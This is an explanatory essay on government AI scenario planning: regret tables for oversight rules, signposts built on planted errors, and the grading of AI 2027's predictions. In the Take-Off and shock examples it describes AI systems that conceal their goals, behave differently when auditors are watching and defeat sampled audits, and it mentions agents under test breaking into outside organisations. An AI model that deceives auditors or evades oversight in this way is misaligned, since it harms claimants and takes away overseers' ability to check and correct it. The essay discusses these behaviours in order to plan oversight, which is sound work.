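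Researchers could separate some of these influences by giving journalists, programmers and benefit claimants the same question and a randomly assigned main character. If programmers wrote about a loss of control whichever character they had, their background would be the better explanation. If everyone wrote about it when the main character was a programmer, the character would be the better explanation. The people counting these stories should not know who wrote them and should agree in advance on what counts as a loss of control.

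Workshops would be harder to compare, because one persuasive person can change what everyone in the room writes. If 120 people work in 12 groups of 10, researchers have closer to 12 independent results than 120. They would need to run many groups, including several with the same mix of participants, to find out how much groups differ by chance.

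## How do governments plan with these scenarios?

A set of scenarios does not tell a department what to do. The Government Office for Science recommends three exercises for turning its AI scenarios into plans:

| Exercise | Question | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Backcasting | Which steps would lead to the future we want? | A shared vision for 2030 and a roadmap |
| Stress testing | How would this policy perform in each scenario? | A more resilient strategy, with clearer assumptions and points at which to adapt it |
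| Testing against shocks | What would an unexpected event do to the plan? | A list of weak points, with contingency plans |

### Working back from 2030

In backcasting, officials first describe the future they want, either as a single vision or as outcomes they would want in every scenario. They then work backwards from 2030 to the present, listing the actions and conditions needed at each stage. They separate what the UK controls from what it can only influence, and pick out the steps that would help in several futures.

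Suppose a benefits agency wants every claimant it refuses in 2030 to have access within ten days to a caseworker who can judge the claim and reverse the decision. Those caseworkers must be able to decide claims unaided by 2029, so their training has to start in 2027 and be funded in the next budget. The AI supplier must also hand over the evidence behind each refusal, which the agency can demand when it renews the contract. The agency controls the training and can influence the supplier, but it has no say in how fast AI improves. Meeting the goal depends mostly on recruitment and the supplier contract, even though the goal concerns claimants' legal rights.

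Backcasting is harder when people cannot picture the desired future. *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* (Lempert, Welburn and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to use history to help them picture it. On 12 June 2024, RAND and the Long Run Institute brought 12 people together in Washington for seven hours. The group included business leaders, technologists, government staff and one former member of Congress from each party.

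The organisers supplied two scenarios set in 2045, in which AI has helped humanity flourish. In Rising Choir, humanoid robots do more than 95 per cent of daily tasks, and an AI tool combines the opinions of billions of people so that they can take part in decisions, from local matters to treaties. In The Singularis, AI systems allocate resources, and people with and without AI enhancements live in harmony.

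Two groups each took one scenario and pretended to have written a best-selling book in 2045 about how this surprising success came about. They had to explain what happened between 2025 and 2030, what followed, and which surprises helped or got in the way. A journalist who covers AI then interviewed each group about its book. Over lunch, the organisers presented histories of technologies that displaced workers, of the booms and crashes that came with inventions such as electricity, and of the monopolies of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. The groups then revised their accounts.

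In the morning, the Rising Choir group mostly disputed its scenario. The other group described how The Singularis could come about. Patients ask for AI enhancements to treat chronic illness or disability, regulators approve them, and their use gradually extends beyond medical treatment. In the afternoon, both groups talked more about institutions. Participants argued that governments have few sources of up-to-date technical advice outside the large technology companies. Governments need independent advice for oversight because they can't check a system if everyone who understands it works for the company selling it.

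The workshop produced policy themes, such as new approaches to monopoly and more international cooperation, but no dated roadmap of the kind the Government Office for Science wants. Lempert and colleagues call the workshop a pilot and suggest that future participants write their own scenarios, which would probably take two days.

The choice of goal also deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. In both of these hopeful futures, AI has a large role in public decisions. In Rising Choir, developers around the world can audit the opinion-gathering tool, but it could misreport what billions of people think in ways that are hard to find by reading its code. A group that adopts such a future as its goal may end up planning for weak oversight without discussing it.

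### Planning for 2045 in a world nobody chose

Governments usually can't choose the conditions their policies will operate in. *Building a European AI Ecosystem of Excellence* (Aires Gomes, Crichton-Miller et al., 2025) describes a two-day exercise that took this into account. CEPS, a Brussels think tank, asked 21 experts how AI might change European innovation and labour markets by 2045.

On the first day, the experts developed eight scenarios from two matrices. One matrix crossed global governance of AI (coordinated or fragmented) with whether markets or governments drive research. The other crossed the pace of AI progress (exponential, or fast at first before levelling off) with AI's effect on work (replacing people or helping them). The experts then voted on which scenarios belonged together. They mostly linked market-led research with fast progress and automation, and government-led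 research with slower progress and help for workers.

The organisers built two futures from these links. They gave the fast future coordinated governance and the slow one fragmented governance, because the more obvious pairing would have produced a simple dystopia and utopia. On the second day, the experts worked back from each future to find policies that would give the EU a strong AI sector under those conditions. They found this difficult because they had to accept constraints they would have liked to remove. For the fast future, they also couldn't agree on how anyone would make a profit once AI had driven production costs towards zero.

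Kyosovska and Crichton-Miller (2026), in *Through the silicon crystal ball*, set out the resulting recommendations, which include:

| | Fast, market-led future | Slower, government-led future |
|---|---|---|
| **Companies and research** | Uniform EU business rules, quicker approval of AI-enabled drugs, compulsory open-source development | Public computing power, tax incentives and funding for small specialised companies |
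| **Work and income** | A universal basic income, perhaps paid for by taxing robots | Early retirement for some, retraining, and taxes on gains from AI |
| **Education** | Money to retrain in areas of high demand | AI in school curricula and professional training |
| **Public life** | More participatory democracy | AI in health, safety and education, with continuous evaluation |

CEPS found three needs common to both futures: competent public procurement, a voice for workers, and policies that change as evidence comes in. All three would help with oversight. An agency that buys AI competently can insist on seeing records, and workers who have a voice can report that nobody has time to read the files. But the experts were planning for a strong and inclusive AI sector, so oversight came up mainly where it served that goal. Quicker drug approval might weaken oversight, depending on which checks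 regulators shortened.

The group working on the fast future also sorted its ideas by difficulty. Tax incentives for retraining and standards for data quality looked fairly easy. Giving workers a say across many professions looked harder, and sharing the gains from automation looked hard and slow. The group noticed that existing institutions were often least able to carry out the most necessary policies. Some members thought governments could act quickly, as the United States did in the New Deal, while others doubted that elected governments could keep up with automation at all.

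### Stress testing three rules

In a stress test, officials start with a policy instead of a goal. The Government Office for Science tells them to ask what would help or hinder the policy in each scenario, who would gain or lose, and what they should start, stop or change now. Officials can organise the answers by scoring the options.

Suppose a ministry is considering three rules for AI systems that decide benefit claims. Under the first, a person must sign off every decision. Under the second, auditors check a sample and can suspend the system. The third imposes no duty to check. Officials score how well each rule would serve claimants and taxpayers in three of the UK scenarios, with 10 as the best score. All the scores are invented:

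| | Slow Burn | Transformation Economy | Take-Off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human sign-off on every decision | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| Sampled audits with power to suspend | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| No duty | 6 | 8 | 0 |

In Slow Burn, AI still needs regular human intervention, so reviewing each decision is worthwhile. In Transformation Economy, the AI rarely errs, and requiring human sign-off mostly adds delay. In Take-Off, the leading system has harmful goals of its own, and failing to require human checks would be disastrous.

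No rule is best in every scenario, so the officials calculate each rule's regret, which is how far its score falls below the best score in the same scenario. In Transformation Economy, for example, sign-off scores 4 and the best rule scores 8, so sign-off has a regret of 4.

| | Slow Burn | Transformation Economy | Take-Off | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-off | 0 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Audits | 1 | 1 | 0 | **1** |
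| No duty | 2 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Audits are the rule with the smallest "largest regret". The calculation needs no probabilities, so it can be done even though the Government Office for Science provides none. The result is also fairly robust, because audits would still be chosen if their score fell by two points in any one scenario.

Now suppose an expert on deceptive AI joins the group. She points out that the leading system in Take-Off is good at hiding its faults, so auditors would probably see a clean sample and never use their power to suspend it. She also argues that compulsory sign-off would slow the handover to AI and keep caseworkers employed. The group changes the Take-Off scores to 6 for sign-off and 1 for audits:

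| | Slow Burn | Transformation Economy | Take-Off | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-off | 0 | 4 | 0 | **4** |
| Audits | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| No doubt-free option: no duty | 2 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

Sign-off now wins, although the scores for the other two scenarios haven't changed. All the scores are only judgements, but the exercise shows that the result depends on the ones for Take-Off. With the other scores fixed, sign-off wins only if it beats audits by more than four points there. The officials can stop arguing about Slow Burn and ask whether auditors could catch a system that is trying to pass the audit, and whether sign-off would help when people approve almost everything, as they do in Take-Off. They could start on the first question now by having auditors examine test systems built to deceive them.

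Planners can also try to improve the losing option. Suppose the ministry kept a team of caseworkers to decide some claims by hand, and this raised the audit score in Take-Off from 1 to 3. The largest regret for audits would fall to 3, and audits would win again. Audits would still win if the cost of the team lowered their score by a point in each of the other scenarios.

Regret has weaknesses as a guide. A point lost in Take-Off counts the same as a point lost in Slow Burn, although the first might stand for a catastrophe and the second for a longer queue. Regret also leaves out how likely each scenario is. If the other two scenarios are equally likely, the expert's scores give sign-off a higher average than audits only when the chance of Take-Off is above about 17 per cent. An official who thinks Take-Off very unlikely could reasonably prefer audits and accept the larger regret.

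### Adding a shock

Scenarios describe lasting conditions, so stress-testing a policy against them may not show how it would cope with a sudden event, or shock. The Government Office for Science divides shocks into policies that fail, trends that stop and events that nobody expected. In its example of a failing policy, governments and AI companies agree on checks for AI systems, but nobody can evaluate a general-purpose system in all its uses. Officials then ask whether the shock would make some scenarios more likely, how it would change conditions in their field, and what they could prepare.

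The ministry could test its audits against one invented shock of each kind:

- The audits fail because the system handles files differently when it can tell that an auditor will read them.
- The supplier, which everyone expected to stay in business, closes with a month's notice.
- A court cancels every automated refusal of the past two years.

If the agency refuses 20,000 claims a month, the court ruling would require it to reconsider 480,000. Twenty-five caseworkers who each properly reconsidered 20 a day would need about four years. The ministry could not recruit and train enough people after the ruling in time to help claimants who need the money that month. A reserve of trained staff would help with the second and third shocks but not much with the first, which calls for audits that the system can't recognise.

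### What the health department did

The Government Office for Science says that departments across government have used its 2023 scenarios to stress-test policies, but it does not name the policies or say what changed. Its 2026 report includes a case study from the Department of Health and Social Care, though.

The department adapted the newer set, assuming that AI would be highly capable and asking how the health system would deploy, govern and gain from it. For instance, it partly recast the uncertainty about global cooperation as a question of whether the UK builds its own AI or buys it. The department chose Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, extended each further into the future, and compared their effects on patients, staff, equality and the health and care systems. It then interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and people from the AI sector about whether the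 scenarios were believable and complete, and used the answers to refine them.

Assuming that AI will be capable focuses the exercise, but it leaves out Slow Burn and Open Frontier, in which AI still needs people to step in occasionally. A hospital that planned only for the three chosen futures could be short of staff if progress slowed. The list of effects also has no separate heading for who would review an AI system's clinical decisions, although the issue might come up under questions about patients or staff.

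The case study ends with better scenarios, but does not report a strategy that failed the test or a policy that the department changed. The accounts of the RAND and CEPS exercises, which took place outside government, do not report either outcome. These sources document that governments use AI scenarios, but not that the scenarios changed a decision, though officials may have changed drafts without publishing the reason.

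### Turning a weak signal into a signpost

The Government Office for Science also asks planners how they would know which future they were moving towards, and what they would have to measure. A weak signal alone rarely answers these questions. The participants in Piedmont listed people delegating more tasks to AI as a weak signal, but an organisation could watch delegation grow for ten years without finding a reason to act on a particular day. A signpost adds a measure, a threshold and a response agreed in advance.

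The rate at which staff overrule the AI would be a poor measure, since it also falls when the AI improves. A signpost for falling oversight at the benefits agency could use planted errors instead:

- Measure: every quarter, an outside body hides 100 wrong decisions among the files awaiting review and counts how many the caseworkers catch. It removes the rest before they affect anyone.
- Threshold: caseworkers catch fewer than 70.
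- Response: the agency stops giving the AI new kinds of claim, cuts each caseworker's load and starts training independent auditors.

The threshold for acting has to leave time for the response. Suppose caseworkers now catch about 80% of errors, review becomes nearly worthless below 55%, and the rate could fall by five points a year. If auditors take three years to train, the agency must start training them when the rate reaches 70%, because it could fall to 55% by the time they are ready.

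If caseworkers really catch 80 per cent of such errors, their measured rate would fall below 70 per cent by chance in fewer than 1 in 100 quarters, so false alarms would be rare. If their true rate had dropped to 60 per cent, one quarter's results would show the drop about 97 times in 100.

Managers will be tempted to lower the threshold when they get close to it, which is a good reason to publish it and have someone else do the counting. Caseworkers may also learn to recognise planted files. The signpost measures only whether people can spot the kinds of errors someone thought to plant, so the agency would need another signpost for its ability to stop the system.

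### Putting decisions in order

Signposts are part of a broader method called adaptive pathways. Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues set it out in 2013, using long-term water management in the Rhine delta as their example. Planners list the available actions, estimate the conditions in which each would stop working, and map which actions would still be possible at that point. A higher dyke, for instance, works until the river exceeds a certain level. The scenarios differ on when that will happen, but the planners don't have to decide which scenario is right, because they watch the river and prepare the next action in time.

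The benefits agency could plan its oversight in the same way, again with invented figures:

| Arrangement | Prepare the next step when… | It has failed when… | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers review every refusal | they catch fewer than 70 of 100 planted errors | they catch fewer than 55 | Sampled audits with power to suspend |
| Sampled audits with power to suspend | in a yearly drill without the AI, the agency pays fewer than 80 per cent of claimants on time | it pays fewer than 60 per cent | Caseworkers take back the most serious claims |

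The agency might need the second arrangement by 2029 in Take-Off, but might keep the first until the 2040s in Slow Burn. Either way, it knows what to do next and avoids paying now for measures it may never need.

The order of the steps matters because some decisions remove later options. The last step in the table requires caseworkers who can decide claims unaided. If the agency dismisses them when it moves to sampled audits, it saves money for several years but cannot take the last step when it needs to.

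The method also depends on accurate measurements. Engineers can measure a river reliably, but the leading system in Take-Off conceals its goals and could make every figure look safe until it was too late to respond. For that scenario, planners would need some limits that apply even without a warning. They might, for example, bar any AI system from controlling both payments and the records used to audit them.

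### Decisions that cannot wait

Governments can make some choices about oversight only while people still exercise it. The clearest example is recording how well people decide claims without AI. An agency can do this only while it still employs caseworkers who did not learn the job from the AI system. The agency must also keep the documents behind its decisions when it makes them, because an inquiry in 2037 can't re-examine decisions from 2027 without them.

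An agency could in principle rebuild lost skills, but it would need teachers who can judge a claim on their own. Keeping a small group of people practising these skills is much easier than starting again.

Contracts belong on the list because an agency loses bargaining power once it depends on a supplier. Before then, it can insist on access to records, a right to suspend the system and help moving to another one. Afterwards, the supplier can refuse, as the American companies do on a larger scale in "Silicon Blackmail".

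Laws are easier to postpone, because Parliament could create a right to a human hearing in 2040 as easily as in 2027. But the law would not supply the people to conduct the hearings, so the right might only lead to officials signing more decisions.

Governments may fail to make these choices in time, even if they never decide against them. Experts at CEPS discussed a "sleepwalking scenario", in which change is so gradual that politicians pay little attention until the consequences are hard to reverse. They were talking about jobs, but human checks on AI could disappear in the same way. In their scenario of fast change, events might move too quickly for any law to keep up. Both scenarios give governments a reason to act early, even if they don't know which pace to expect.

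Acting early has drawbacks. A strict rule written in 2027, for example, may suit the AI of 2040 very badly, which is a reason to start with measures that keep options open. Stored records, a yearly comparison of the system with unaided caseworkers, and a tested way to pay people without it would be useful whether a later government wanted more human review or less.

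## Do scenario exercises improve foresight or decisions?

Nearly all the participants in Piedmont who gave feedback were pleased with the workshop, but people can enjoy a workshop without changing their opinions. To find out what an exercise achieved, we need to know whether it changed anyone's judgement and whether its scenarios resembled what happened later. An exercise may do only one of these. A scenario that never happens could still lead a ministry to make a good decision, and a ministry could describe 2030 accurately but do nothing about it.

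### Experiments with students

Supporters of scenario planning often tell stories about companies it helped. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* recounts how a credit union survived the 2001 collapse of Enron, its only corporate sponsor. The credit union's managers had considered futures in which they could not depend on Enron for growth, and had reduced their dependence on it. Such stories are weak evidence, because few people write about a firm that prepared for its sponsor's collapse if the sponsor then did well.

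Early experiments gave conflicting results about how scenarios affect people's confidence. Schoemaker had MBA students forecast figures such as their company's market share and give a range around each forecast. They gave wider ranges after using scenarios, which suggests they had become less sure. He suggested that the conjunction fallacy might help by making overconfident people take an unfamiliar future more seriously. But in a 1996 experiment by Kuhn and Sniezek, psychology undergraduates who read scenarios became more confident in their forecasts than a control group. Schoemaker had no control group, and his students knew more about what they were forecasting. Either difference might explain the conflict.

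Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, tested 252 graduate management students for framing bias, the tendency to choose differently depending on how the same facts are presented. For example, an official might approve a system described as deciding 97 claims in 100 correctly but reject it if told that it gets three in 100 wrong. Scenario planning reduced this bias. It also improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did, but the students rated that quality themselves, and people may think better of a decision after working hard on it.

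The laboratory study *Overcoming strategic persistence* used a more objective test. Players in a business simulation had to abandon their old strategy to succeed, and scenario analysis helped them do so by making them believe in a new one. The effect depended on how well they had been doing before. But because the game rewarded change, the study could not show whether scenarios help people recognise when to keep their present strategy.

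### Experts with real investments to judge

In *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) worked with people much closer to actual decisions. Three American transport agencies invited company executives, government planners and other experts to one-day workshops to consider investments in roads, railways and ports over the next 30 years.

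A few days before two of the workshops, the experts recorded whether they thought the agency should make each investment and how sure they were. The researchers then assigned them at random to different scenarios, balancing the groups by type of employer. Each group spent the morning on one scenario. Its members watched a video about it, discussed what the region would need, and divided 100 points among the investments according to their usefulness in that future. They also vetoed one to three investments as wasteful. They then answered the original questions again, spent the afternoon comparing results from all the scenarios, and answered a third time.

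At one workshop at a port, the experts changed 288 of 404 judgements after the morning session, either reversing a recommendation or becoming more or less sure of it. When a group had found an investment useful in its scenario, 39 of the 62 changed judgements moved in the investment's favour. When the group had found it wasteful, 48 of 70 moved against it. The experts' average confidence barely changed over the day, from 81.1 to 81.4 per cent.

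Working on one scenario therefore seems to make people favour whatever suits that future. A department that studied only Take-Off might want more human sign-off, while one that studied only Transformation Economy might want to abolish it. Neither would have learned anything about which future was coming. This is a good reason to use several scenarios, even when time is short.

The third workshop tested whether considering several scenarios made experts prefer flexible plans. For 13 kinds of infrastructure, 27 experts chose strategies ranging from building specific projects to setting money aside for later decisions. The share of choices for the least flexible strategy fell from 65 to 50 per cent, while the share for the two most flexible rose from 20 to 34 per cent.

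These results are encouraging but need some caution. There was no control group, because the agencies wanted advice from everyone they had invited. People often answer the same question differently a few days later, so some judgements would probably have changed without any scenarios. The experts at the port had also just voted in front of colleagues, and may have wanted their next answers to match. In the third workshop, participants could see from the questionnaire which strategies were more flexible. That workshop's 351 pairs of answers came from only 27 people, but the statistical tests treated the answers as independent, which probably made the result look more certain than it was.

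Phadnis and colleagues measured whether judgements changed, but nobody could yet know whether the judgements had improved, because the investments were supposed to serve the region for 30 years.

### From freight to AI

The freight experts were judging familiar things. A port planned in 2014 will still be a port in 2044, but an agency may replace its AI system several times before a rule about that system expires. Officials with less experience might change their minds more easily without forming better opinions.

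Scenario exercises may do little to change the minds of people who are already certain. At the port, experts who had been completely certain of a judgement changed it 37 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent overall. People who are very sure of their views on AI disagree with each other, so a workshop might mostly influence the undecided. The shift towards flexibility could help a benefits agency that needs to keep trained caseworkers and stored records. But a minister could describe having no rule as the flexible choice, then find in 2035 that the people who could have enforced a rule have left.

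Changing participants' minds may not change what their organisation does. McKinsey's *Overcoming obstacles to effective scenario planning* observes that managers who know the method well often assume they can delegate it to subordinates. If they do, the people whose judgement changes are not the ones who make the decision. A ministry could easily have the same problem if junior officials attend the workshop and the minister reads a one-page summary. The freight experts were also not accountable for their recommendations, whereas a senior official might have to defend an unpopular choice to a parliamentary committee.

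The experiments also tested only a single use of scenarios. An organisation that returns to the same set every year might learn more from it or become too attached to it. With AI scenarios, it would also have to decide what to do with the parts that have gone out of date.

### What the British revised after three years

The Government Office for Science produced its first AI scenarios in 2023 and warned that parts of them might soon date. It did not publish them until April 2025. The new set followed in June 2026, with an annex that matches old scenarios to new ones and explains some changes in their scores. The two sets of published scores reveal other changes that the annex does not mention:

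| 2023 scenario | 2026 counterpart | Changes the annex lists | Other changes in the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | Slow Burn | Access from 1 to 2; use from 2 to 1 | Access is 3 in the narrative |
| AI "Wild West" | Open Frontier | Capability from 3 to 1 | None |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Transformation Economy | Use from 3 to 5 | Capability from 4 to 3; safety from 5 to 4 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | Take-Off | Safety from 4 to 1; cooperation from 2 to 1 | Access from 1 to 2; use from 5 to 4 |
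| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Merged into Take-Off | – | – |
| None | Augmented Growth | New scenario | – |

The bottom of the Government Office for Science's capability scale has moved up, so the lower scores do not mean that the office now expects weaker AI. In AI Disappoints, which scored 1, the technology had improved "somewhat" since the early 2020s and investors were looking for something else. In its replacement, Slow Burn, which also scores 1, AI writes nearly all code and outperforms experts in several fields. The office changed the name because it now considers AI unlikely to "conclusively disappoint".

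Progress since 2023 explains that change well. The office cites data from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, on the software tasks that leading models can complete about half the time. The time a skilled human would need for these tasks grew from about four minutes to 12 hours by February 2026. Capital spending by the largest technology firms also more than doubled between 2023 and 2025. A slowdown before 2030 is still possible, but it would now start from a much higher level.

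Most of the other changes had little to do with events. The office raised the use score in Transformation Economy because AI could not displace so many workers unless many firms adopted it. It cut the safety score in Take-Off partly because a score of 4 did not fit a story about dangerous AI. The office could have made both corrections in 2023 by checking the scores against the narratives, so a department can find mistakes in its scenarios without waiting for events.

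The old set's general findings are easier to compare with events than its narratives. In 2023, the Government Office for Science expected a few large companies to dominate the most advanced AI over the next few years, and its 2026 report describes them as still dominant. It also thought that highly capable open models could emerge, and by 2026 they had, with China in the lead. But the office would not have been wrong if they hadn't, because it claimed only that they could. The scenarios have no probabilities and can overlap, so hardly anything that happens by 2030 could prove the set wrong either.

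### The signals from Piedmont

In April 2024, participants in Piedmont named three weak signals of AI with its own agency: growing delegation of daily tasks, news channels that AI runs on its own initiative, and an AI "winning" at politics.

People used AI much more by late 2025, but the evidence on whether they delegated more to it is mixed. Weekly users of ChatGPT rose from about 200 million in mid-2024 to 800 million in late 2025, according to the Government Office for Science. Programmers let AI agents work more independently, but agents meant to order dinner or manage a household budget did not attract many users in 2025.

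The other two signals are hard to score because Caswell and Fang report no test for disputed cases, such as a channel that AI runs but a person pays for.

Perhaps the clearest evidence of AI acting outside human control came in 2026, when agents under test broke into outside organisations. The Piedmont group's three signals did not cover such incidents. The group was discussing news, so it had no particular reason to list cybersecurity tests, but a newsroom watching only for those signals would have missed this warning.

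### A scenario that could fail

AI 2027, published in April 2025, made much riskier predictions. It describes month by month how AI might progress, with figures for companies' revenue, computing power and test scores. In its scenario, AI goes during 2027 from fully automating programming to superintelligence that far exceeds human abilities.

The AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario, published a first set of grades on 12 February 2026. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, estimated that progress on the measurable predictions was running at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. They judged most of the descriptive predictions to be on pace. Some of the results were:

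| Prediction for 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| AI scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by the middle of the year | The best score was 74.5% |
| The leading company's annualised revenue reaches $18 billion | OpenAI reached about $20 billion |
| A company is worth $500 billion by June | OpenAI reached this value in October |
| The leading company is 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals | The lead among American companies was 0 to 2 months |

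The pace figure is actual progress divided by the progress the scenario predicted. AI's score on the programming test started at 72 per cent. The scenario predicted that it would rise by 13 points, but it rose by 2.5, about a fifth as much. Forecasters in one survey also overestimated progress on this test, predicting a score of 88 per cent by the end of 2025, when the actual score was 81.

If everything continued at 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, events that were 21 to 33 months away in April 2025 would take about 32 to 51 months, putting the leap to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect growth in computing power and staff to slow, which moves their estimate to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Neither range is a finding, because progress on the 2025 measures may be poor evidence of whether AI can make that leap at all.

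#### Marking their own work

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded a scenario they had helped to write, and several of their choices affected the result. They averaged the grades by category. Averaging the 15 predictions individually would have given a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84, but seven of them concerned computing power and would have dominated the result. The length of programming tasks AI could complete grew at 104 per cent of the predicted pace when measured against their model's central path, but at 66 per cent when measured against the graph they had originally shared, which contained an error.

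They deserve some credit for leading with the less flattering overall figure and publishing a spreadsheet that others can check. Grades from an outsider using rules fixed in advance would still be more convincing.

The scenario received one low grade because its writers had overestimated how much AI was already speeding up AI research in early 2025. The AI Futures Project explains that they made this estimate before the release of a trial in which AI tools slowed programmers down. Correcting the starting point put actual progress behind the scenario, although research may have sped up at about the rate the writers expected. In a later reply to an outside review on Second Thoughts, they added that AI companies' revenue had moved further ahead of the scenario since the grading.

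The statements that matter most for human oversight were the hardest to grade. In the scenario, researchers cannot tell whether a model is honest or has only learned to appear honest when someone can check. Lifland and Kokotajlo say much of their description of how companies train models was already true when they published it, so it earns little credit as a prediction. On another site, a reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* argued that nobody can grade a claim that a model shares human aims until something goes badly wrong. Even a year without failures could not establish such a claim, which a single failure could refute.

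### Vague enough to be right

In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that scenario writers are more likely to be right if they are vague or avoid taking a position. But he said that working out a future in detail gives people specific ideas to examine, even if each is unlikely.

*2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of graded forecasts, illustrates why specific predictions are easier to grade than vague ones. One forecaster gave a 60 per cent chance that a certain type of AI model would solve one of mathematics' million-dollar Millennium Prize problems in 2025. None did, so the grader marked the prediction false. Elon Musk had predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by then. The grader called this "mostly false" but had trouble evaluating it, because AI was much better at some things than others.

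Even AI 2027 is vague in places. It predicted that companies would update their models "frequently", and its writers later judged that they had. One reader, who had taken the word to mean retraining every day or week, thought the prediction deserved a lower grade.

Precise scenarios also go out of date faster. Some of the months described in AI 2027 have already passed, and some of its measures may no longer be the best ones. Lifland and Kokotajlo wanted to follow several newer tests in 2026 but had made no predictions for most of them, because the tests did not exist when they wrote the scenario. Slow Burn will stay usable for longer, partly because it is less specific.

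A ministry could keep a broad story about officials who stop reading files and attach a few dated claims to it, such as "by the end of 2028, caseworkers at one of our five largest agencies will catch fewer than 70 of 100 planted errors." If caseworkers at all five agencies caught at least 70, the claim would be wrong, and the ministry would have to explain why or revise the story. It could replace the claim without rewriting everything else, as long as it kept the old one on record.

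### When a warning works

A scenario can also fail to come true because people took it seriously. In its 2023 scenarios, the Government Office for Science assumed no new British policies, though it admitted that government inaction before 2030 was implausible. If ministers act and the harms never appear, a reader in 2030 may conclude that the office exaggerated.

The credit union's warning was easier to judge because its managers could protect themselves from Enron's collapse but not prevent it, so everyone could see what they had avoided. A ministry that keeps its caseworkers from losing their skills has no such evidence, because it has prevented both the loss of skills and the harm that would have followed.

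Forecasters can also easily excuse a bad forecast by claiming that their warning prevented the outcome. Kokotajlo wrote an earlier scenario in 2021 about AI up to 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of his later co-writers, praises its accuracy but lists a predicted rise in AI propaganda among its misses. The miss alone doesn't show whether warnings like his helped prevent that rise or whether it was never going to happen.

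It is easier to judge whether a scenario's warning was sound if its writers state what they expect if nobody acts, and which action would change it. Suppose they predict that benefits agencies will lose their ability to judge claims by 2030 unless they keep some caseworkers practising without AI, and ten of 20 agencies follow this advice. If seven of the ten that ignored it lose the ability, but only one of the ten that followed it does, the warning was probably sound, even though 12 of the 20 agencies kept the ability. If only one agency in each group loses it, the writers probably exaggerated the danger.

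The comparison would be imperfect because agencies that follow such advice may also be more careful in other ways. A ministry could reduce this problem by randomly choosing which agencies start the practice first. For a warning about the whole world, such as Take-Off, there is no second group to compare. The best available check would be whether the earlier steps in the story happened and whether anyone can show what interrupted them.
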